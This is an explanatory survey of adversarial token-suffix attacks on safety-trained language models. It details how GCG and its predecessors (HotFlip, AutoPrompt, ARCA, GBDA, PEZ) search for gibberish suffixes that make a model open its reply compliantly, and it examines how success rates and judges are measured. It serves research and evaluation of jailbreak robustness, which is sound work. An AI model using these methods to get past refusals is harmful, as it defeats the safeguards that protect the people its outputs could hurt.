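# Optimized and random token suffixes in attacks on safety-trained language models

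## Refusal training, token suffixes and two ways to look for one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models to the public usually give them further training, called safety training, so that they refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. In a suffix attack, the attacker tries to get past the refusal without changing the model or rewording the request, by adding a short run of symbols, often gibberish to a human reader, after the request.

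*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a gradient-based method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), can find such strings reliably. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) found them without gradients, using random search guided by the model's output probabilities. Both methods improve a suffix step by step. The alternative is to draw each suffix at random, and much of the interest of the subject is in how much the two approaches differ, and why.

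### Tokens and refusals

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ entries. Llama 2, a chat model Meta released in 2023 and a frequent target in this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000. Given the tokens so far, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model assigns each of the $V$ tokens a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities. In random drawing, a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it.

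Refusal training adjusts the model's weights so that, after a harmful request, tokens that open an apology become likely and tokens that open an answer become unlikely. Most of the change in these probabilities is at the very start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this pattern "shallow safety alignment" and reports that just promoting simple refusal openings in a model without safety training makes it about as safe as a trained one. The protection is lost when anything causes the reply to open differently, because from there on the trained model behaves much like the untrained one.

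Newer training methods try to spread the change across more of the reply. Researchers check this by comparing the model before and after training at each position of the reply. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence that stays high well past the opening on safety questions and is very low on general questions. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. The effect of training is spread over that assessment and fades afterwards. These measurements show where training changed the model, but its resistance to an optimized suffix has to be measured separately.

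### The target string and its loss

A step-by-step search needs a number that improves when the suffix improves. Zou and colleagues use the probability of a target string, an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. They argue that this is better than using the probability of one particular harmful answer, because many different answers would serve equally well and a fixed answer ties the suffix to a single request. The target repeats the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", a suffix could score well by changing the subject, and the model would agree to do something else.

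If the target string consists of tokens $x^\star_{n+1},\dots,x^\star_{n+H}$ and the input, suffix included, is $x_{1:n}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

Lower is better for the attacker, who may change only the suffix.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about cake. An attacker asks for a sponge recipe, and the target is the three tokens "Sure", "," and "here". With the initial suffix, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. The full target has probability 0.009, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 3.91 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 4.71. The attacker then swaps one token of the suffix, and the first probability rises to 0.2 while the others stay the same. The loss falls to 2.41, and the target becomes ten times as likely. The model would still refuse most of the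 time, so someone reading only its replies might miss the improvement, but the lower loss gives the attacker a reason to keep the swap.

In this example, most of the loss comes from the first token, which refusal training affects most. Once the total loss drops below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the target string has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will produce the whole string. A model that begins with a compliant opening usually goes on to give a harmful answer, but a low loss doesn't guarantee this.

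### Blind sampling and sequential search

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes of that length, roughly 10⁹⁰. Only 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 of them differ from a given suffix in exactly one token.

Blind sampling ignores this structure. It draws all 20 tokens uniformly at random, tests the result, discards it and starts afresh. If a fraction $p$ of all suffixes works on a given request, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent draws is

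$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

and the average wait for a success is $1/p$ draws. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, illustrate the formula with $p = 0.01$, where 90 attempts already give a 60% chance. With $p$ at one in a billion, the same 90 attempts give a chance of about one in eleven million. The size of the space appears nowhere in the formula. What matters is how common working suffixes are, and that has to come from experiment, since 10⁹⁰ is equally compatible with a $p$ of one in fifty and one in 10⁵⁰.

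Sequential search repeatedly makes a small change to the current suffix, measures the loss and builds on the changes that help. Each attempt depends on earlier ones, so the formula above does not apply. At each step, the search tests only some of the current suffix's 640,000 neighbors, the suffixes that differ from it by one token, instead of drawing from all 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. Search effort is usually measured in evaluations, each of which is one run of the model on one candidate suffix. GCG at its default settings tests 512 candidates in each of 500 iterations, or 256,000 evaluations per request. That total is 40% of the number of neighbors a single suffix has, but the evaluations are spread over the neighbors of up to 500 different suffixes.

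In this literature, "random search" usually means a sequential method. Andriushchenko and colleagues take the term from a 1963 work by Rastrigin. Their algorithm changes a few adjacent tokens at a random position and keeps the change only if it raises the log-probability of a target token. Because this selection is not random, a high success rate for random search is not evidence that random strings work.

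### What the attacker can observe

The attacker's level of access to the model determines which searches are possible. An attacker who has the weights (white-box access) can compute gradients, which estimate how each possible token swap would change the loss before trying it. An attacker who sees only output probabilities can score a candidate suffix after running it, but has no gradients to help choose which candidates to run. An attacker who sees only text can't compute that score either. A refusal reads the same whether the probability of compliance was one in ten or one in a billion, so the attacker can't detect the small gains that an incremental search builds on.

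Andriushchenko and colleagues listed these levels of access for models in their 2024 experiments: full access for the Llama and Gemma models, log-probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and only tokens for Anthropic's Claude models.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that someone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. White-box attacks still matter for other models, because Zou and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on open models also worked, at widely varying rates, on several closed ones. Jain and colleagues also propose that model evaluations account for how much computation an attacker has. In attacks on image classifiers, researchers traditionally limit how far the attacker may alter the picture, so that a person would not notice.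 Nobody inspects a chatbot's input that way, and computation is the real constraint. They estimate that GCG required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack gets a response that a judge counts as compliant. Most of the requests come from three collections.

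- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG, has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 behaviors, a fixed evaluation procedure and its own trained classifier as judge.
- JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 behaviors, a public archive of attack strings and a leaderboard that labels each entry by level of access.

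The strictest way to judge an attack is to check whether the model produced a specified string exactly. The result is unambiguous, but the method applies only when the attacker wants one particular string. For open-ended requests, the method that takes the least compute is to search the response for a list of refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if none appear. The third option is to have a model judge the response, using either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written instructions.

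The absence of a refusal is weak evidence that a model complied. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna, an open chat model, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, GCG had a success rate of 34% as measured by refusal phrases, 4% by a trained classifier and 18% by the language model.

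Comparing judges with human labels gives limited evidence of which judges are better. The table gives the percentage of responses on which each judge agreed with people in two studies, which used different sets of responses.

| Judge | Agreement in Mazeika and colleagues | Agreement in Chao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2% | 78.3% |
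| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | not tested | 90.7% |

Matching refusal phrases ranks last among these judges in both columns, but the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 swap places. Chao and colleagues included 100 harmless exchanges that superficially resemble harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly flagged many of them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later compared six judges and again ranked the HarmBench classifier above JailbreakBench's judge, but it ran the latter's instructions on a different underlying model. Agreement therefore depends on the judge, the underlying model and the set of responses.

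*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a worse result. It compared model judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found the judges, on average, only slightly better than chance. The humans labeled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the result applies to doubtful cases and would understate the judges' accuracy on a sample full of plain refusals. However, the doubtful cases are the ones that inflate an attack's success rate.

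Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the effect of judging errors into a formula. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, the rate one should expect to measure is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In the JailbreakBench comparison the refusal-phrase rule had a TPR of 90.9% and an FPR of 64.2%. With those error rates, an attack that really worked on 10% of requests would score about 67%. Nor can one correct every published figure with the same two numbers, since the error rates themselves vary with the attack and the model under attack. An attack that tends to produce incoherent text may fool a judge more often than one that produces clean refusals.

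Other evaluation choices also affect measured success rates. Under refusal-phrase judging, Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could shift success rates by up to 30%. They settled on 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench generates 150 by default. The number of tries per request matters even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a rival method beat GCG by 89% to 31%. The rival could pick its best from 392 responses per request, while GCG had one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still describes separating a system's robustness from the effects of the evaluation process as a difficulty for benchmarks.

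Repeating a request can get a model to comply without any suffix. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unaltered, at a temperature of 0.8. The language-model judge classified at least one response as compliant for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at 42%. A test that samples many responses to a request with a suffix, random or optimized, therefore needs a control that samples the same number without one.

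## Gradient-guided token replacement before July 2023

GCG built on search methods that researchers had developed for other purposes, at first to fool text classifiers. All of these methods have to choose which of the many possible single-token changes to a text to test.

### Pixels and tokens

An attack on an image classifier usually starts from the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Every intermediate result is still an image, and because the steps are small, the gradient predicts their effect well.

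Tokens can't be changed by small amounts in this way, because entry 4,001 in the vocabulary is not a slightly stronger version of entry 4,000. The model first looks up a token's embedding, a list of $d$ numbers written $e_v$ for token $v$, and every later step is differentiable. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient with respect to the embedding, but a small step away from $e_v$ gives a vector that belongs to no token, and an attacker who can only type text can't submit it. The attacker has to move all the way to another token's embedding, but the gradient is reliable only near $e_v$.

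As a result, attacks on text were for years weaker than attacks on images. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that one of the best word-replacement attacks of the time cut a news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, whereas attacks on image classifiers could reduce accuracy to zero on almost any task.

### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

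*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate how replacing one token with another would change the loss. It represents the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector $x_i$, which has $V$ entries, all zero except for a 1 at the current token. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the current token's embedding. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to entry $b$ of the one-hot vector is the inner product $e_b^\top g_i$, where $e_b$ is the embedding of token $b$.

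Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ lowers entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} \;=\; e_b^\top g_i - e_a^\top g_i \;=\; (e_b-e_a)^\top g_i .$$

The estimate is the inner product of the gradient with the difference between the two embeddings. It is the linear term of a Taylor expansion, and the omitted terms grow with the distance between $e_a$ and $e_b$.

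The attacker from the previous section, who wants a sponge recipe, has a loss of 4.71. If embeddings had only two numbers, the current token might be at (1, 0), with a gradient there of (2, −1). A candidate at (0.5, 1) differs from the current token by (−0.5, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −1 − 1 = −2, a promising swap. A candidate at (1.2, 0.1) gets +0.3 and looks slightly harmful. A distant candidate at (−3, 2) gets −10, which would put the loss at −5.29. This is impossible because a negative log-probability cannot be below zero. The estimate for the distant token may still have the right sign, but the attacker has to run the model to find out. Later methods therefore mostly use the estimate to shortlist candidates, then measure the exact loss of each.

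The estimate is useful because it takes little compute. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position, and the remaining work is a set of inner products. For a 20-token suffix on Llama 2, this covers all 639,980 possible single-token replacements, each of which would otherwise need its own evaluation.

HotFlip's main target was a neural network that reads news articles character by character and assigns them to one of four topics. The attack tried to raise the loss on the correct topic, so it looked for the character changes with the largest estimated increase in loss. It could alter up to 10% of the characters and used beam search, which carries several partial solutions forward at once (here ten). It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues also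 tested a greedy attack that queried the classifier with random character changes and used no gradients. This attack did worse, though its greedy selection made it closer to guided random search than to blind sampling.

HotFlip did poorly when it replaced whole words. Against a classifier of movie reviews, it produced only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly. It allowed only one or two swaps, and each new word had to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. Few words meet these conditions, so the low success rate is little evidence of how well the gradient estimate works. An attacker who appends gibberish to a request doesn't face these restrictions.

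### Triggers that work on any input

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) left the original text unchanged and added a few tokens, usually in front. They also looked for a universal trigger, a single sequence that would work on every input. To find it, they averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, used the inner product above to pick the top candidates for each position, and measured the exact loss of those candidates on the batch. Checking more candidates per position greatly improved the results. Restarting from different random triggers led to similar final losses, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist.

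The target models were small by current standards. Adding three words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding ten cut it to 13%. Another model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the single word "nobody" made it label 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow as contradictions, because no word in the training data is more strongly associated with contradictions.

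GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was the target closest to a chatbot. The researchers optimized a six-token trigger to make its 117-million-parameter version produce racist text. They labeled 63 of 100 samples explicitly racist, compared with 2 of 100 when the prompt was only the trigger's one token naming a racial group. The same trigger gave 58 of 100 on a version three times as large, which the researchers had not used in the optimization. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse such output.

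The experiments on question answering include an early comparison of searched and partly random strings. They target BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting a span from a paragraph. The attacker inserts a sentence containing a fixed wrong answer and chooses the words around it. The table gives the percentage of questions on which BiDAF returned the attacker's answer. The random words were drawn from the ten that most often accompany answers to that type of question, and their figure is for the best of 20 draws.

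| Question | Wrong answer alone | Random associated words | Optimized words, shuffled (average) | Optimized words in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 34.8 | 42.9 |

The optimized trigger performs best in every row, but it also had a larger budget, since the search could check about 100 candidates at each position. The effect of shuffling the trigger's words is more informative. For "who" and "where" questions, most of the trigger's effect survives in random order, so it comes mainly from the choice of words. For "why" questions, almost none survives, so the search had found a particular order that random shuffling would rarely produce.

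### AutoPrompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same technique to find out what a language model already knows, not to attack it. The method searches for prompts that bring out this knowledge in BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (355 million), models that fill in blanks in a text. It adds trigger tokens to an input, such as a movie review, and adjusts them until the model fills the blank with a word that indicates the correct label.

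1. Take one trigger position and compute the gradient of the correct label's log-probability over a batch of examples.
2. Rank every token $w$ in the vocabulary by $e_w^\top \nabla \log p$ and keep the top $k$, between 10 and 100 in the experiments. The current token's term from HotFlip's formula drops out because it is the same for every candidate.
3. Put each of the $k$ tokens in place, run the model on a separate batch and record the exact probability.
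4. Keep the prompt with the highest probability and start the next round.

With AutoPrompt's prompts, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers had written by hand. The same change raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. The best prompt for RoBERTa was a string of mostly unrelated words. AutoPrompt changed little in the trigger-search algorithm, but it showed that the search could steer a general language model toward a chosen output through input tokens alone. GCG later built directly on AutoPrompt.

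### Searching in a continuous space

Another approach is to make the problem continuous, solve it by gradient descent and convert the answer back into tokens. The simplest version takes a small gradient step from the current token's embedding and then picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Wallace and colleagues found that this converged more slowly than the swap estimate. If the step is too small, the nearest token is still the current one, so the search makes no progress.

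The method of Guo and colleagues, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), optimizes a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It keeps a matrix $\Theta$ with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry, and turns each row into probabilities $\pi_i$. The model receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings, $\sum_j (\pi_i)_j\, e_j$, which might be 60% of one word and 40% of another. To keep the mixtures close to real tokens, GBDA adds random noise $\gamma$ and sharpens the result (the Gumbel-softmax method):

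$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+\gamma_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+\gamma_{iv})/T\big)} .$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, each mixture approaches a single token. The whole expression is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust $\Theta$. After optimization, the attacker draws up to 100 texts from the distribution and stops at the first that works. Some draws fail even when the optimization has gone well, because it minimized the loss on mixtures of tokens, whereas a real prompt consists of single tokens.

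Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on classifiers built from GPT-2, BERT and a multilingual model, XLM, and brought accuracy below 10% in almost all cases. On the news classifier, GBDA reduced accuracy to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for the older attack. These results are strong, but the task was fairly easy because the attack only had to change a label, often one of two or four, whereas a suffix attack has to make the model write a particular string.

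Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, dealt with the standstill problem in another way. Their algorithm, PEZ, keeps a continuous copy $P$ of the prompt's embeddings. In each step it finds the nearest real tokens $P'$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the continuous copy:

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P),\qquad P \leftarrow P-\eta\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P').$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Small steps accumulate in $P$ while $P'$ stays the same, until one of the embeddings in $P$ is closest to a different token and the prompt changes. The idea came from methods for training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

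PEZ was not designed to defeat refusals either. Wen and colleagues used it with the image-and-text model CLIP to find short descriptions from which an image generator, Stable Diffusion, would reproduce a given picture. They also used it with GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) to find prompts for classifying text. On movie reviews, PEZ reached 88.1% accuracy, against 80.8% with no added prompt. A prompt made of vectors that did not have to match real tokens reached 93.35%, so restricting the prompt to the vocabulary lowered accuracy. Their comparison method, "AutoPrompt-SGD", scored 87.6%, but it is a variant that takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest real tokens, without the shortlist and exact checks of the original AutoPrompt. The result therefore does not show that PEZ beats the original, which the researchers had ruled out because it required too much computation.

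### ARCA

Jones, Dragan and colleagues returned to swapping one token at a time in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). They wanted to find bad behavior in a model before its release, such as an insulting reply to a harmless-looking prompt. The auditor may not know the exact insult in advance, so their algorithm, ARCA, can search over the prompt and the output together. For each position in turn, it ranks all tokens by an estimated score, computes the exact score for the top few and keeps the best.

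ARCA changes the estimate in two ways. HotFlip takes the gradient at the current token, which may be a poor guide to distant ones. ARCA puts $k$ randomly chosen tokens $v_1,\dots,v_k$ in the position, takes the gradient at each, and scores a candidate $v$ by the average,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v^\top\,\nabla_{e_{v_j}} F ,$$

where $F$ is the objective to be maximized. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging reduces noise and describes the objective better across the whole vocabulary. The other change concerns output tokens. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later ones but ignores how probable the token itself is, and for the last output token it is zero. ARCA computes the missing part exactly, which takes one forward pass for all candidates at once.

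The tests used GPT-2 Large and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In the experiment most like a suffix attack, the optimizer had to find a prompt of two to eight tokens that the model would complete with a fixed toxic phrase of one to three tokens. For three-token phrases on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs, AutoPrompt in 29% and GBDA in 4%. Since the output was fixed, ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt came entirely from the averaging. These percentages exclude phrases for which no optimizer ever found a prompt. With those included, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded, and it was unclear whether the missing prompts were hard to find or did not exist.

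### A test with known solutions

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) met the same ambiguity in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* when they tried ARCA and GBDA on chat models. They tried to make each model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens by placing 30 adversarial tokens inside the user's message. Unlike in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the attacker did not control the text directly before the output, because the chat software adds a marker after the user's message to open the model's reply. With the adversarial tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on Meta's LLaMA, and 8% on Vicuna, the only one of the three with safety training. GBDA succeeded in 16%, 10% and 1%.

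The numbers could mean that safety training is a good defense or that the attacks were poor. To separate the two explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. They put many token sequences in front of each of a set of Wikipedia passages, trying every possible sequence if there were few enough and otherwise a million random ones, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. For instance, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may close the bracket instead if an opening bracket stands before the name. They chose the rarest continuation as the target, and the optimizer then had to find any sequence of the same length that produced it.

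The researchers made eight sets of such cases, with 2 to 20 tokens under the attacker's control and a target that turned up about once in a million. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. When the optimizers could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force scored 100%, but only because the cases had been found that way. The formula in the previous section gives a fairer figure for blind sampling: if one sequence in a million works, a million fresh draws succeed about 63% of the time. That is still far above ARCA's rate, but it takes a very large number of evaluations.

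Carlini and colleagues concluded that the optimizers were too weak to tell a robust model from a vulnerable one, and that their failure was no evidence of robustness. The test strongly supports the claim that the optimizers were weak, because they missed known solutions on GPT-2, the easiest of the three models to attack. Their failure to break Vicuna would therefore be little evidence that it was robust. But the test does not show that Vicuna was vulnerable, since all the test cases were on GPT-2 and none of the targets was harmful.

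In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported attacks on models that accept images as well as text, some of them built on Vicuna. These models convert an image into vectors and feed them to the language model alongside the text embeddings. Pixel values can be changed by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them, and within 500 steps it made every model tested produce the chosen toxic output in 100% of cases. Some continuous inputs could therefore defeat the safety training. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimizer would find a sequence of real tokens that could do the same, but this remained unproven. A month later, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG had made Vicuna reproduce 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt and none for GBDA or PEZ.

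## Greedy Coordinate Gradient, July 2023

Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023 and presented it as a careful combination of existing ideas. They took the compliant target string from earlier work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, and the gradient estimate from HotFlip by way of AutoPrompt. Their main change to the search was small. AutoPrompt picks a position before each round and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG considers every position in the suffix at once.

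### One iteration

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats five steps.

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the request, the current suffix and the target string. This gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector at every suffix position, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_i^{(v)} = e_v^\top g_i$.
2. At each position $i$, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative derivatives, $\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k_v\big(-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_i^{(v)}\big)$.
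3. Make $B$ copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick a position uniformly at random and replace its token with one drawn uniformly from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on each copy and compute the exact loss.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new current suffix.

Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix, $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 iterations. The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of the 639,980 single-token changes possible with Llama 2's vocabulary. GCG tests 512 of these swaps per iteration, a tenth of the shortlist, or 256,000 over the full run. The 500 gradient computations add little computation to this. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-center graphics processor.

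A random tenth of the shortlist probably doesn't contain the best swap, but it almost always contains one of the best 1%. If a fraction $q$ of the shortlisted swaps is good enough, treating the draws as independent gives a chance of $1-(1-q)^{512}$ that a batch of 512 contains at least one of them. That chance is 9.5% for the single best swap, where $q$ is 1/5,120, and 99.4% for the best 1%, or about 51 swaps. Testing the whole shortlist would take ten times as many evaluations and gain little unless the best swap is much better than the next 50.

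The batch does not include the current suffix, so GCG adopts the best copy even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's. This lets the search leave a suffix that none of the tested swaps improve, but the last suffix of a run may not be the best. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) therefore used the suffix from the iteration with the lowest loss in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. GCG also keeps no record of the suffixes it has evaluated, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster-GCG* that about 6% of its evaluations were repeats.

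A second version of the algorithm searches for one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the losses and gradients over the requests, first limiting the length of each gradient so that no single request dominates. The search begins with one request and adds another whenever the current suffix succeeds on all those so far. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all the requests. The sums can also include several models, which is simplest when the models share a vocabulary. Each candidate suffix needs a separate run for every request on every model, so an iteration with 25 requests on one model takes 12,800 runs instead of 512.

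### Why the gradient only makes the shortlist

A swap is a large move, so HotFlip's estimate is unreliable for distant tokens. In the sponge-recipe example, where the loss was 4.71, HotFlip predicted a change of −10 for a distant token and −2 for a nearer one. Suppose running the model gives a loss of 5.30 for the distant token and 3.90 for the nearer one. An attacker who trusted the estimates would choose the distant token and raise the loss. GCG shortlists both tokens, measures their losses and keeps the nearer one.

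Li and colleagues tested the gradient estimate by comparing its ranking of tokens from GCG's shortlists with the ranking by true change in loss. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. Over 640 samples, the coefficient was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when they penalized tokens for being far from the current one, which supports the explanation that distance causes part of the estimate's error.

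The figure of 0.044 covers only shortlisted tokens. It shows that the gradient is a poor guide to which of them is best, but not whether they are better than the rest of the vocabulary. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) provides some evidence on this, using GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature. When replacements were drawn from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens that the gradient ranked highly. Among the top 1,024 tokens, improvements were about equally common at every rank, but the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

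These results come from a different objective, so the effects may differ in size for refusals. They still fit the design of GCG, which can tolerate errors in the gradient because it uses the exact loss to make the final choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version that skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal state. The prediction can be inexact because a bad shortlisted token wastes only one evaluation, and the search will rarely adopt it.

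### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2's chat model. In the test on harmful strings, the 20 tokens made up the attacker's whole message, and the model had to reproduce a given string exactly. The strings averaged 16 tokens. In the test on harmful requests, the suffix followed the request, and a response counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes required human judgment. For both tests, the researchers optimized the tokens separately for each of the first 100 items in the relevant AdvBench collection. In a third test, they optimized a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

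All figures in the table are percentages except the loss.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Loss on strings | Requests, own suffix | 25 requests, shared suffix | 100 new requests, same suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GBDA | 0 | 2.9 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna | PEZ | 0 | 2.3 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25 | 0.5 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88 | 0.1 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
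| Llama 2 | GBDA | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | PEZ | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | AutoPrompt | 3 | 0.9 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 57 | 0.3 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

The exact-string results are the most reliable because they don't depend on a judge. The paper's text gives 55% in one place where the table has 57%. The losses appear to be averages per token, unlike the sum in the earlier formula. An average of 0.1 means each token typically had a probability of about 0.90, and an average of 2.9 means about 0.06. GBDA and PEZ were therefore far from producing the strings, while AutoPrompt often came close but failed.

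In the tests with requests, GCG and AutoPrompt both succeed almost every time on Vicuna. On Llama 2, GCG leads by 11 requests out of 100 when each request has its own suffix. A gap of that size could easily be chance if the two samples of 100 were independent, but here both methods faced the same requests. GCG's lead is much larger when requests share a suffix, at 84% against 35% on new requests, but each figure comes from a single suffix.

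GCG did better on Llama 2 with one suffix for 25 requests than with a separate suffix for each, which is surprising because a separate suffix only has to work on one request. The shared search ran the model more times per iteration, which may have helped, or the result may have been luck. Mazeika and colleagues later found the opposite on HarmBench's standard behaviors, where separate suffixes succeeded on 34.5% of requests to the same Llama 2 model and shared ones on 20.0%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 36.0% and 5.5%.

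The ranking of the four methods held up better. As judged by the HarmBench classifier, GCG succeeded on 90.0% of the standard behaviors on Vicuna, AutoPrompt on 75.5%, PEZ on 18.2% and GBDA on 16.3%. On Llama 2 the rates were 34.5%, 17.0%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Vicuna complied with 21.5% of the same requests without any suffix, so PEZ and GBDA did no better on that model than sending the requests unchanged.

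The comparison with PEZ and GBDA is less even than the table suggests. Zou and colleagues used each of these methods to optimize 16 sequences at a time for 500 steps and kept the best one. Each method therefore used 8,000 runs of the model, each with a gradient, while GCG used 256,000 evaluations. PEZ and GBDA failed with that many runs, but the experiment didn't test how they would do with 30 times as many.

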